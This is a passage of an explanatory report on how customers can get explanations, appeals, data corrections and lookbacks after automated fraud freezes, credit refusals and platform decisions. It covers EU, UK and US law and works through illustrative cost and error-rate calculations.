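If the company audits 384 of a month's 518,400 freezes, a wrongly frozen account has about a 1 in 1,350 chance of being in the sample. Auditors who judged every case correctly would find around 38 of the 51,840 wrong freezes. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that under random inspection, the share of frauds an inspector catches rises only in proportion to the share of transactions inspected. The same holds for wrong freezes, so the company would have to check half of all freezes to find half of the mistakes.

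No regulator in the EU, the UK or the US appears to treat sampling as human involvement in each decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO calls ad hoc spot-checking insufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no meaningful human involvement. An audit also does not satisfy a customer's right to human intervention, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* describes as a review people can request "on a case-by-case basis". Colorado's right to review likewise belongs to the individual consumer, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

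The EDPS checklist lists sampling as a form of auditing, separately from the oversight of individual decisions. It suggests sampling, for example, 10% of decision logs and including both positive and negative outcomes. At the example company, checking 10% of all decisions would take 96,000 reviewers, far more than an audit needs. Checking 10% of freezes is more realistic. It would take 96 reviewers, who would find up to 173 wrong freezes a day.

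When auditors find a wrong freeze, the company should lift it. Pinterest keeps measurement separate from enforcement, so its audit labels trigger no action against the sampled content or its users. This protects the statistics from pressure to reach a particular verdict, but a payment company has no good reason to leave an account frozen once it knows an honest customer can't reach her money. It can record the auditor's judgement first and then correct the account. In the monthly audit, that would help about 38 people. The other 51,800 would have to complain or depend on some other check.

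## Giving reasons and running appeals

A customer whose account has been wrongly frozen can appeal, but she needs to know that software made the decision and which facts counted against her. Under EU data protection law she mostly has to ask for this information, while Colorado requires the company to send it.

### Explanations on request in the EU

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision that software made alone. The company normally has a month to answer and can take up to two more months for complex requests.

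The Court of Justice explained what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

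A lender might write, "We would have approved the loan if your monthly income had been €2,400 instead of €2,100." This is easy to understand and shows the applicant which income figure the lender used. If she earns €2,500, she knows what to dispute. But a refusal usually has many such explanations. If the lender had said, just as truthfully, that it would have approved a smaller loan, she would not have learned that its income figure was wrong. A good explanation gives the recorded values of the main factors as well as the change that would have altered the result.

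Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if an employee made the final decision. It therefore helps applicants who may fall outside the GDPR's rule because their lender employs competent reviewers. But the high-risk duties for credit scoring don't start until December 2027, so an applicant refused a loan today should rely on Article 15 of the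 GDPR. Article 86 will rarely help a customer whose payment was blocked, because fraud detection isn't on the list.

For payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive is often more useful. A bank that refuses a payment order must tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. A similar duty applies when it blocks a card. Neither duty applies where another law forbids the disclosure, and the duty on blocked cards also has an exception for security. The customer in Lyon may therefore be entitled to a reason for her declined payment, even though the decline is too minor to give her a right to human review.

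### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

Under rules adopted in November 2026, a company in Colorado has 30 days after an adverse outcome to send a notice explaining the part the software played, according to Staney. If the customer asks for more information, the company has another 15 days. Rule 6 of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft shows in most detail what the department wanted companies to write in these notices.

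Under the draft, the notice had to state the decision, the roles of the software and of any human reviewer, and the main reasons. A reference to "internal standards or policies" was too vague. If a score was one of the main reasons, the notice had to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. In one example, a tenant was charged a double deposit because software had put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

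Two other requirements would especially help someone deciding whether to appeal. If a single fact had led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, the company had to say so in the notice. If the company had lacked information, it had to list what was missing. An applicant can do something about a missing employment record, but may decide not to appeal against a fixed cut-off.

The draft also stated that a company doesn't comply if it can't explain how its software influenced a decision or can't accurately give the main reasons. So a lender that buys a score it can't explain would break the rule each time it relied on the score to refuse someone.

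Even so, some of the notices the department considered adequate would help applicants little. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason. In the comment published by Contestability, Thornhill points out that an applicant who is given only a category of data doesn't know what to investigate. If an employer wanted twelve months' relevant experience and its records showed four, the applicant needs both numbers to argue that the record is incomplete or that the employer misapplied its criterion.

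Businesses objected to two of the disclosures. The October draft required companies to name their data sources, including individual data brokers, and presumed that they knew where their suppliers had obtained the data. Crenshaw asked for categories of source instead, because large companies may be unable to trace every item. The act requires "types, categories, and sources", and he argued that categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. Tracing data through several suppliers is difficult, but a category such as "public records" doesn't tell a customer which court holds the mistaken record. If the company named at least its direct supplier, she could start tracing the mistake there.

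His other objection was that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. A single applicant learns very little from one score, but a criminal group with hundreds of accounts could learn much more. That risk is greatest for fraud models, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention. This objection is therefore weaker for the credit and rental scores the act covers.

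### A useless notice and a usable one

Suppose the example company freezes the account of a customer who has just arrived in Lisbon with a new phone. It could send her this message:

> We have restricted your account following a review under our security policy. We are unable to provide further details.

She can't tell whether a person was involved, what looked suspicious or whether she can do anything. The word "review" may even lead her to believe that an employee has already considered her case. A usable notice might read:

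> Our software froze your account at 14:05 today. No employee has checked the decision yet. The main reasons were a login from a phone you had not used before and, 11 minutes later, a payment of €1,480 to a hotel in Lisbon. If you did both, you can tell us by replying to this message or calling the number on your card. A booking confirmation will help. An employee will answer by 18:05. Until then, you can spend up to €100.

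A thief would learn very little from the second notice, because he already knows he used a new phone and tried to pay a hotel. It would be riskier to add that the software ignores new phones after 48 hours, or that it would have allowed €1,400. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested for credit could therefore help people commit fraud. A payment company can usually describe the events that led to a freeze without revealing the thresholds.

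The company would have to generate these notices from the factors that determined the score. If it gave a standard reason for every freeze, some customers would send evidence about a hotel bill that had not affected the decision.

### When the law forbids an explanation

Banks and payment companies must report suspected money laundering to the authorities. The law in the EU, the UK and the US forbids them to tell the customer about the report, an offence often called tipping off, because the customer could then move the money or destroy evidence.

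The ban covers the report and any related investigation, so the company can usually still confirm that the account is blocked, accept documents and explain how to complain. It can also have someone review the case, because the reviewer is allowed to see the reasons even though the customer is not. This appeal is much weaker than an ordinary one, since the customer has to guess which of her payments she needs to explain.

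If the company gives reasons for every freeze except those involving suspected money laundering, a launderer who receives no reason can infer that he is under suspicion. The company can reduce this risk by also withholding reasons in some serious fraud cases, but honest customers caught up in those cases would then get no explanation. It could also use the ban on disclosing suspected laundering as an excuse for never giving reasons. One safeguard is to require staff to record the legal ground for withholding a reason before they send the notice, so that auditors can later check whether the ground was genuine.

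### Filing an appeal

Colorado's August draft required a company to offer at least two ways to request a review, one of them online if it had a website or app. Customers had to be able to file at any hour, in few steps and without creating a new account. The form had to let them say why they wanted a review, identify the information they disputed and attach evidence.

The draft let companies require customers to log in to an existing account. This is reasonable for a refused loan but could prevent a customer from appealing an account freeze, if the freeze also locks them out of the app. The example company would need a telephone line or web form that works without a login.

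The company also has to check that the person appealing isn't the thief. A code sent to the customer's phone proves little if the thief has taken over her number. The company should rely on something that predates the suspicious activity, such as an address or a second phone number on file for years. Under Colorado's draft, the company couldn't charge for an identity check or impose an unreasonable one, and if the check failed, it had to explain how to fix the problem.

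Once the company knows who is appealing, it should pass the case to someone who didn't make the original decision and who meets the legal standards for reviewers described earlier.

### Deadlines and relief during the appeal

Legal deadlines suit refused loans better than frozen accounts. The GDPR sets the same one-month limit for requests for human intervention as for requests for information, and Colorado allows 45 days for a review. Suppose 207 wrongly frozen customers a day win their appeals. If each appeal took 45 days, about 9,300 of them would be waiting for their money at any given time, compared with about 35 if each appeal took four hours.

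Interim relief means limiting the harm while an appeal is pending. It is simplest when a decision takes away something the customer already has. A company that wants to cut a credit limit or send a debt to collectors can usually postpone doing so for a few days at little cost. It can't provisionally grant a refused loan in the same way, because the applicant may spend the money before the review ends.

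A suspected account takeover is harder to handle, since lifting the freeze during the appeal would let a thief use the account. The company can allow limited spending, as in the Lisbon notice, or payments to people the customer has paid for years. Neither would help someone who has to pay a hospital abroad that evening, so the appeals team also needs a way to move urgent cases to the front of the queue.

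### The reply and the outside body

The reply should state the result, the evidence the reviewer considered and why that evidence did or didn't change the decision. "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" gives the customer nothing to answer. The company might instead write that the booking confirmation she sent was for a different hotel from the one that requested the payment. She can then send the right document or explain that the hotel uses another company to take payments.

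Thornhill distinguishes the factors behind the software's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. The distinction matters most in the reply to the customer. A high fraud score may explain why the software froze the account at 14:05, but by 18:05 an employee has seen the customer's evidence and needs her own reason to keep the account frozen.

If the company refuses, the customer may be able to go to an outside body. In the EU and the UK, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue. For a payment dispute in the UK, she can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the company if she accepts it. Colorado offers much less, because only the attorney general can enforce its act. According to Staney, companies have 60 days to cure a violation. The attorney general might act against a company that ignores thousands of appeals, but is unlikely to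 get one customer's account back.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California lets a business choose between offering an opt-out before an automated decision and offering an appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn it. Either way, people can find out what output the software produced about them and how the business used it, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

A business that offers an opt-out has to run an alternative process for anyone who asks, and describe that process in its notice before it uses the software. If it offers an appeal instead, only people unhappy with a decision have a reason to request one.

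Suppose a large landlord receives 10,000 rental applications a year and refuses 3,000. If 5% of applicants opt out of automated decisions, employees have to decide 500 applications. If 10% of the refused applicants appeal, employees have to decide 300 appeals. The landlord would probably prefer appeals to opt-outs, even though each appeal takes longer because the applicant has sent evidence.

An appeal is also better for most applicants, who can't know in advance whether software will misjudge them. The opt-out is more valuable to someone with good reason to expect a mistake, such as a person who shares a name with a convicted fraudster. It also protects an applicant who would win an appeal only after the flat had gone to someone else.

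### Complaints against online platforms

The Digital Services Act sets out the most complete appeal system of any law covered here. Article 17 requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account to send a statement of reasons. It has to include:

- the restriction imposed, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- whether automated tools found the content or made the decision
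- the law or contract term that the user allegedly broke, and why
- the ways to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. Software may delete a video by itself, but staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

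According to the European Commission, users challenged 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, or about 226,000 a day. If each review took two minutes, the platforms together would need about 1,260 reviewers a day, and at ten minutes about 6,300. The industry could manage either number, since TikTok alone had 3,738 moderation staff for the EU. But the Act sets no minimum time per complaint, and approving the software's answers in batches could count as "supervision". Unlike Colorado, the EU doesn't forbid AI assistance at this stage, so a platform could formally comply with reviews as brief as those alleged at Cigna.

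Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. A suspended seller could therefore win after three months and still have to go to court to get the account back.

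### What appeals achieve at the example company

Suppose staff at the example company review a freeze only if the customer appeals. Among wrongly frozen customers, 15% appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Among rightly frozen customers, 5% appeal, and 2% of those who appeal win.

| | Frozen per day | Appeal | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly frozen | 1,728 | 259 | 207 |
| Rightly frozen | 15,552 | 778 | 16 |
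| All | 17,280 | 1,037 | 223 |

At 20 minutes each, handling the 1,037 appeals requires 58 reviewers. The reviewers correct 207 wrong freezes a day and mistakenly unfreeze 16 accounts. The other 1,521 wrong freezes remain, 1,469 of them because the customer never appealed.

Appeals are a fairly efficient way to find mistakes. Each reviewer handling appeals corrects 3.6 wrong freezes a day, compared with 1.4 if people review every freeze. Reviewing only the freezes where the model had low confidence does slightly better, at 4.3, but appeals can also catch wrong freezes where the model had high confidence.

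### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

Of 1,037 appeals, 223 change the decision, an overturn rate of 21.5%. The error rate for freezes is 10%. The two rates differ because wrongly frozen customers are three times as likely to appeal as correctly frozen ones, and because reviewers make mistakes.

Let *e* be the error rate, *a* the share of wrongly frozen customers who appeal and *b* the share of rightly frozen ones who do. Let *w* and *v* be the shares of these two groups' appeals that succeed. Then

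overturn rate = (*e* × *a* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *b* × *v*) / (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

The company can observe the overturn rate, but it can't calculate *e* from that rate without knowing the other four quantities. The next table varies one of the five quantities at a time.

| Change | Error rate | Appeals per day | Overturn rate | Wrong freezes put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,037 | 21.5% | 207 |
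| Wrongly frozen customers appeal twice as often | 10% | 1,296 | 33.2% | 415 |
| Rightly frozen customers appeal a fifth as often | 10% | 415 | 50.7% | 207 |
| Reviewers uphold half as many justified appeals | 10% | 1,037 | 11.5% | 104 |
| The software makes twice as many mistakes | 20% | 1,210 | 35.4% | 415 |

A clearer notice could produce the second row and a broken model could produce the last, but a manager watching the appeals would see almost no difference between them. The fourth row is worse because the overturn rate falls when reviewers get lazier, so a company that sets a target for a low overturn rate would be rewarding lazy reviewers.

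Successful appeals provide a minimum error rate. If the reviewers are right about nearly all of the 223 freezes they lift, at least about 1.2% of the day's freezes were wrong. Only a sampling audit can show how many more were wrong. With an audited error rate of 10%, the company can calculate that appeals corrected 207 of 1,728 wrong freezes, or 12%. That percentage is a much better measure of the appeals process than the overturn rate.

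### Published appeal figures

Published overturn rates vary widely, and so does the share of decisions that people contest.

| Decisions | Period | Contested | Changed, of those contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims on YouTube | First half of 2021 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers | 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Platform decisions in the EU, complaints to the platform | First two years of the Act | Unknown | 30% |
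| Platform decisions in the EU, out-of-court bodies | First half of 2025 | Unknown | 52% |

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' files and claims those that match. Content ID made more than 722 million claims in six months, according to YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021). Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won about 2.2 million. But the copyright owner, not an independent reviewer, answers the dispute first, and the uploader also wins if the owner doesn't reply within 30 days, so some of those wins show only that nobody defended the claim. Some uploaders with a good case may also give up, because pursuing it can end in a formal copyright strike against their channel.

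Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, require advance approval for many treatments. In 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests, according to the health policy organisation KFF (2025) in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The figures don't show how many refusals involved software.

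The successful appeals amount to 9.6% of all refusals, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Critics often cite high reversal rates as evidence that most refusals are wrong, but doctors probably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so the true error rate is likely to be well below the 82% reversed on appeal. Some refusals were also reversed because the doctor sent records that the insurer hadn't seen. Still, an insurer that reverses four fifths of appealed refusals has good reason to audit a random sample of the others.

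According to the Commission, the EU's out-of-court bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in six months, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Most users never take a dispute that far, so these cases are a tiny and unusual fraction of the total. The platforms' own staff see many more weak complaints, so the bodies' higher overturn rate doesn't show that they are more lenient.

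### Who doesn't appeal

Some customers whose accounts are wrongly frozen don't appeal because they have another account. Others never see the notice, can't follow it in a second language, or assume that a company with so much data must be right. Customers may also fear that an appeal will draw attention to them. Colorado's draft prohibited companies from retaliating against people who use their rights, but this reassures only those who know about it.

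These obstacles affect some groups more than others. Suppose two groups of customers each have 864 wrong freezes a day. In the first group 25% appeal, and in the second, whose members are mostly recent immigrants, 5% do. With the same 80% success rate, reviewers correct 173 freezes a day in the first group and 35 in the second. That leaves 691 people a day in the first group still without their money, and 829 in the second. If the company then retrains its model on the successful appeals, the model will get five times as many examples of ordinary behaviour from the first group as from the second.

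The company can make appealing easier by adding a button to the notice that says "This was me, please check". If this quadrupled appeals from everyone, honest or not, the company would receive 4,147 a day and need 231 reviewers. The reviewers would correct 829 wrong freezes instead of 207, and the overturn rate would still be 21.5%.

The 4,147 appeals would prevent about €166,000 of harm a day and cost about €73,000, based on the earlier figures of €10 per review, €200 of harm prevented by each correction and €500 lost for each account returned to a thief. The button would therefore be worth having, even though three quarters of the people pressing it had accounts that were rightly frozen. It would still leave 899 customers a day with wrongly frozen accounts, about 690 of whom never pressed it. To help them, the company could have an employee phone anyone with a long and ordinary account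 history who hasn't responded within a day.

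## Correcting data and disputing errors in credit and payments

Suppose a customer has been with the example company since 2019, but a change of computer systems reset her account's opening date to last month. The fraud model treats her account as new, gives her rent payment a high score and freezes the account. Correction alone would restore the 2019 date but leave the account frozen. Reconsideration means deciding about the freeze again. If she obtains only that, an employee may lift the freeze but leave the wrong date in place, and the software may freeze the account again when the next rent is due.

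### The right to correct data in the EU

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. This right applies regardless of how small a decision based on the data was or whether software made it. The company normally has a month to answer. It must also report the correction to anyone it has given the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

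Article 16 doesn't require the company to redo a decision it based on the wrong data. To have the decision reconsidered, the customer needs the right to contest it under Article 22, which covers only significant decisions that software made alone. When the company declines an ordinary card payment, she usually has only the right to correction. Correcting the data may let her next payment go through, but she has still lost the purchase she was trying to make.

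Under Article 18, she can also demand that the company stop using a disputed fact while it checks whether the fact is accurate. This comes close to suspending the decision, but the right concerns the data, and the regulation doesn't specify what happens to a freeze already based on that data. The company can also keep using the data to protect other people's rights, so it could argue that it must keep the account frozen to protect a possible fraud victim.

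Scores are harder to correct than dates. The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines say that Article 16 covers a score as well as the data behind it, but their example shows that this may achieve little. A doctor's software places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if he never develops it, the classification can still be statistically correct. Similarly, a 90% probability of fraud isn't inaccurate just because a customer is honest, since one in ten customers with that score should be. To get her account back, she needs someone to reconsider the decision and judge whether she is honest.

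### Correction and reconsideration in Colorado

Colorado's act lists correction and human review as separate rights, though the summary in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* mentions only correction. According to the Colorado General Assembly's text, people can correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" data, but a company doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations.

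Suppose a lender requires a score of 620 and refuses an applicant who scores 590, partly because her file contains a missed payment by someone with the same name. She can have the missed payment removed, but she can't demand a different score. If the lender rescores her, she gets the loan if her new score is 640, but at 610 the lender refuses her again, this time on accurate data. Only a human reviewer could then consider that her own missed payments all date from a month she spent in hospital.

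The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules connected the two rights. A customer who had corrected her data could ask for reconsideration, and the company then had to make the decision again with the correct data and send her the result. "Where possible", it also had to suspend the adverse outcome until it had made the correction. If the company had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the customer's word was enough to show it was wrong. This would help people whose files contain an unexplained entry from a data broker, because it is hard to prove that something never happened.

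Under the draft, the company could use documents sent with a correction request only to judge whether the data was accurate, so a customer who also wanted a human review would be wise to send them again. If the software had refused her because information was missing, the company didn't have to accept that information until she asked for human review, so it could ignore missing payslips she sent with only a correction form.

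Correcting data doesn't help when the data is already right. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant had always paid on time and never broken the rental agreement, but the software predicted that she wouldn't pay. The reviewer would have to examine the software and, if the landlord couldn't fix it, judge the tenant's evidence afresh.

The October revision kept the exclusion for scores, according to Crenshaw. The revision also covered data that the company used but didn't hold. Within 15 days, the company would have to list every third party that held the data and explain how the customer could exercise her rights with each. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and for a duty to name only the direct supplier. But 45 days is a long time for a refused tenant to wait to learn whom to write to. If she corrects only the landlord's copy, the same mistake may also reach the next landlord. The text adopted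 in November may use different wording for the duties to repeat the decision and suspend the outcome.

Californians have a general right to correct their personal information, but the state's rules on automated decisions don't mention correction, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. Someone who corrects her data after a refusal may therefore have no right to a new decision, unless the business chose to offer appeals instead of an opt-out.

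### Credit decisions in the EU

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives borrowers both an explanation and a review. Under Article 18, when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can:

- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- express a point of view
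- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Because the right applies when an assessment "involves" automated processing, the applicant keeps the right to a review even if a competent employee studied the file, which would take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. If the refusal is based on a credit database, the lender must name the database and the categories of data it took into account, so the applicant knows where to request a correction.

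The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. Article 18 doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a different employee to carry it out, so a lender could comply even if the review is slow and done by the same person who refused the loan.

The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for passing them into national law. An applicant normally relies on the national law rather than the directive itself. France adopted its law in September 2025, but a lender operating in several countries has to check whether each country's rules are in force and how they govern the review.

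### Credit decisions in the United States

US federal law entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the reasons and a way to correct her credit file, but not to a new decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender that uses a complicated model must still give specific and accurate reasons.

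In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, proposed changing the regulation under this act. The proposal dealt with discrimination, including whether a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects, and did not change the duty to give reasons. Under Colorado's August draft, a lender could use its federal notice to satisfy the state's notice rule if it sent the notice within 30 days and explained in it how to correct data and request human review.

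If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant another notice. The lender must name the credit bureau, disclose any score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. If she disputes it, the bureau has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

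Suppose the applicant in the earlier example completes her application on 1 March 2027. The lender may send its refusal as late as 31 March. If she disputes the missed payment that day, the bureau has until 30 April to investigate and another five business days, until 7 May, to send her the result. Almost ten weeks after applying, she has an accurate file but still no loan. The bureau can send the corrected report to the lender if she asks, but the lender doesn't have to reopen her application. She has to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate.

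Most corrections wouldn't change a lender's decision. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their reports with expert help. About a fifth had at least one report corrected after a dispute, 13% saw a score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. Repeating the decision for that last group would cost a lender little, since the software needs only a fraction of a second.

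### How a dispute becomes a code

Credit bureaus don't usually know whether a debt is genuine, so they ask the company that reported it. They do this through e-OSCAR, an electronic system the industry built to exchange disputes.

1. The consumer sends the bureau a letter, perhaps with receipts or a police report.
2. The bureau reduces the complaint to one or two standard codes, such as one for "not his/hers", and may add a short text.
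3. The lender that reported the debt receives the codes and compares the disputed entry with its own records.
4. The lender replies that the entry is correct, or tells the bureau to change or delete it.
5. The bureau updates the file and sends the consumer the result.

The weak point is the comparison between the disputed entry and the lender's records. If a thief opened the account in the consumer's name, those records contain her name, address and social security number, because the thief supplied them. The entry came from the same records, so the two match. The consumer's police report would have shown what was wrong, but for years such reports often got no further than the bureau. In 2012 the CFPB found that bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the data and generally didn't forward the consumers' documents. The industry added a way to attach documents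 in 2013.

US courts have required more than this, although they haven't banned the codes. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what a lender tells it. How much more depends partly on the cost of checking and the harm a mistake could do. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a customer denied being responsible for a credit card debt, and the bank only compared the dispute with its computer records. Another appeals court upheld a verdict against the bank, which hadn't looked for the original application that might have shown who signed it.

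Yet the codes can also limit what the lender must do. In *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2009), a third appeals court judged the lender's investigation by what the bureau had told it about the dispute. A vague code may therefore justify a superficial check, even if the consumer wrote a detailed letter. She can also send her dispute directly to the lender, but she can sue the lender over a poor investigation only if the dispute reached it through a bureau.

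In January 2025 the CFPB fined the credit bureau Equifax $15 million over its investigations of consumer disputes, finding among other things that it had ignored documents consumers sent and let deleted errors return to their files. It also sued another bureau, Experian, alleging that it ran "sham" investigations and accepted lenders' answers even when they were implausible. Experian denied the allegations.

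According to the CFPB, Equifax received about 765,000 disputes a month, or roughly 25,500 a day. Investigating them all properly, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,400 reviewers. At the example company's rate of €10 a review, this would cost €92 million a year. Equifax has annual revenue of more than $5 billion, so the volume of disputes alone is a poor excuse for sending codes back and forth instead of investigating them.

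### Errors in payments

In the US, Regulation E sets a faster procedure for electronic payments from consumer accounts. It covers errors such as a transfer the customer didn't authorise, a wrong amount or a missing entry on a statement. The customer has 60 days from the statement that shows the error to report it. The company then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money within those ten days and lets the customer use it in the meantime. For some payments, including debit card purchases in shops, the 45-day limit rises to 90 days.

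Provisional credit lets the customer use the disputed money while the company investigates, a protection that most review rights don't offer. It also gives the company a reason to finish quickly, since a dishonest customer may spend the credit before the investigation ends.

But a deadline doesn't guarantee a real investigation. In 2022 the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. According to the CFPB, the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with a fraud filter. When a cardholder reported a theft, a few simple flags could lead the bank to deny the claim and freeze the account, cutting the cardholder off from the rest of their money.

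In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires providers to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A provider can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. Providers usually have the same deadline for telling a customer that they have refused a payment order. The directive sets no deadline for responding when the customer uses that notice to correct a factual mistake. But it forbids providers to refuse an authorised payment that meets all the conditions of the contract, unless another law prohibits the payment. A customer who has corrected a mistake can therefore resubmit the order and has a strong argument that the provider must carry it out.

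A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules. The European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on it in November 2025. Under the Commission's original proposal, the regulation would apply 18 months after entering into force, so providers still have to follow the existing directive in December 2026. The agreement makes providers more responsible for stopping fraud, which may lead them to block more legitimate payments.

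### The right to reach a person

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required companies that sell financial services at a distance using online tools such as chatbots to let consumers ask for human intervention. Consumers can ask before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. National laws put this into effect. *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* (Hosford and Burne, 2026) reported that from 3 July consumers in Ireland could refuse to deal with a chatbot when buying financial products. Wilson's report from the same day, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, said only that the right would come "soon".

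The law's purpose is to help people understand what they are buying, so an employee who explains the interest rate on a loan has complied with it, even if she has no power to approve the loan. A customer with a frozen account might reach someone who can only read out that "the account is under review", which isn't a meaningful human review. But a reviewer can restore an account without ever speaking to the customer.

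The right is still useful to someone who doesn't know which form to fill in or can't describe her problem to a chatbot. A company could make it much more useful by letting the employee who answers the phone open a formal appeal and mark it urgent.

### One frozen account under EU and US law

Suppose the example company freezes the account of the customer whose opening date was wrong. It does so on Monday 1 March 2027, the day her rent is due, and she complains at once. Suppose also that a thief took 400 euros or dollars from the account the week before, and she reports this in the same call. If the law is otherwise as it was in December 2026, the company has to meet these deadlines.

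| What she asks for | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The reason her rent payment failed | 2 March, where the law allows a reason | No general deadline |
| The stolen 400 | 2 March | 15 March, at least provisionally |
| A reply to her complaint about the payment | 22 March, later in exceptional cases | No general deadline |
| Correction of the opening date | 1 April, or up to two months later if complex | Usually no right |
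| Human review of the freeze | 1 April, with the same extension, if Article 22 applies | Usually no right |

In the EU, a customer whose account is frozen has a right to almost everything she needs, but the important answers can arrive a month after her rent was due. The GDPR doesn't clearly require the company to let her pay her landlord in the meantime. If the company froze the account because an anti-money-laundering law required it to, she may not learn the reason or have a right to human review.

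In the US, the theft is easier to remedy than the freeze. Regulation E lets her recover the 400 dollars taken from her account, but it doesn't list a freeze as an error, so she can't use it to get access to the thousands still there. State law doesn't help with the freeze either. Colorado's act probably excludes it because the company imposed it to prevent fraud, and California's privacy law exempts her financial data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act won't help because the wrong date is in the company's own records, not in a credit report.

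She could complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies but doesn't decide individual cases. She could also sue. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to make a transfer the customer properly ordered. But that duty depends on the account's terms, which usually allow the bank to block payments it suspects are fraudulent. A lawsuit over a late rent payment would also cost far more than the late fee.

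In either place, the quickest solution is for an employee to notice that a customer with seven years of statements can't have opened her account last month. The employee could then correct the date, rerun the decision and lift the freeze the same afternoon. The change of systems probably reset other customers' dates too, and her complaint won't help them unless the employee reports the fault to someone who can search for the other affected accounts.

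## Correcting everyone affected by the same fault

Software treats matching cases alike, so a fault such as the reset opening date, which froze one customer's account, has probably frozen others. A lookback means searching past decisions for everyone affected by a fault and correcting their cases. It matters most to people who never appealed, because their cases won't be corrected any other way.

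### From one appeal to a search

A lookback has seven steps:

1. Find the cause, which here is the reset date.
2. Stop it by correcting the data, switching off the rule or returning to an earlier model.
3. Search the records for every case that matches the cause. The search should not be limited to the type of decision the customer complained about, since a wrong date may also have led to declined payments and lower credit limits.
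4. Rerun the matching cases with the fault removed and everything else as it was. If the company used its newest model for this, it couldn't tell which results changed because of the fault.
5. Have people check a random sample of the reruns, including some whose result stayed the same.
6. Notify and compensate the people affected, without waiting for them to claim.
7. Watch for the fault to return, for example by keeping some of the affected cases as a test that every new version must pass.

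The fifth step is necessary because a rerun shows only what the software would have decided without the fault, and that decision can still be wrong.

### What the company must have logged

To rerun a decision, the company needs a record of:

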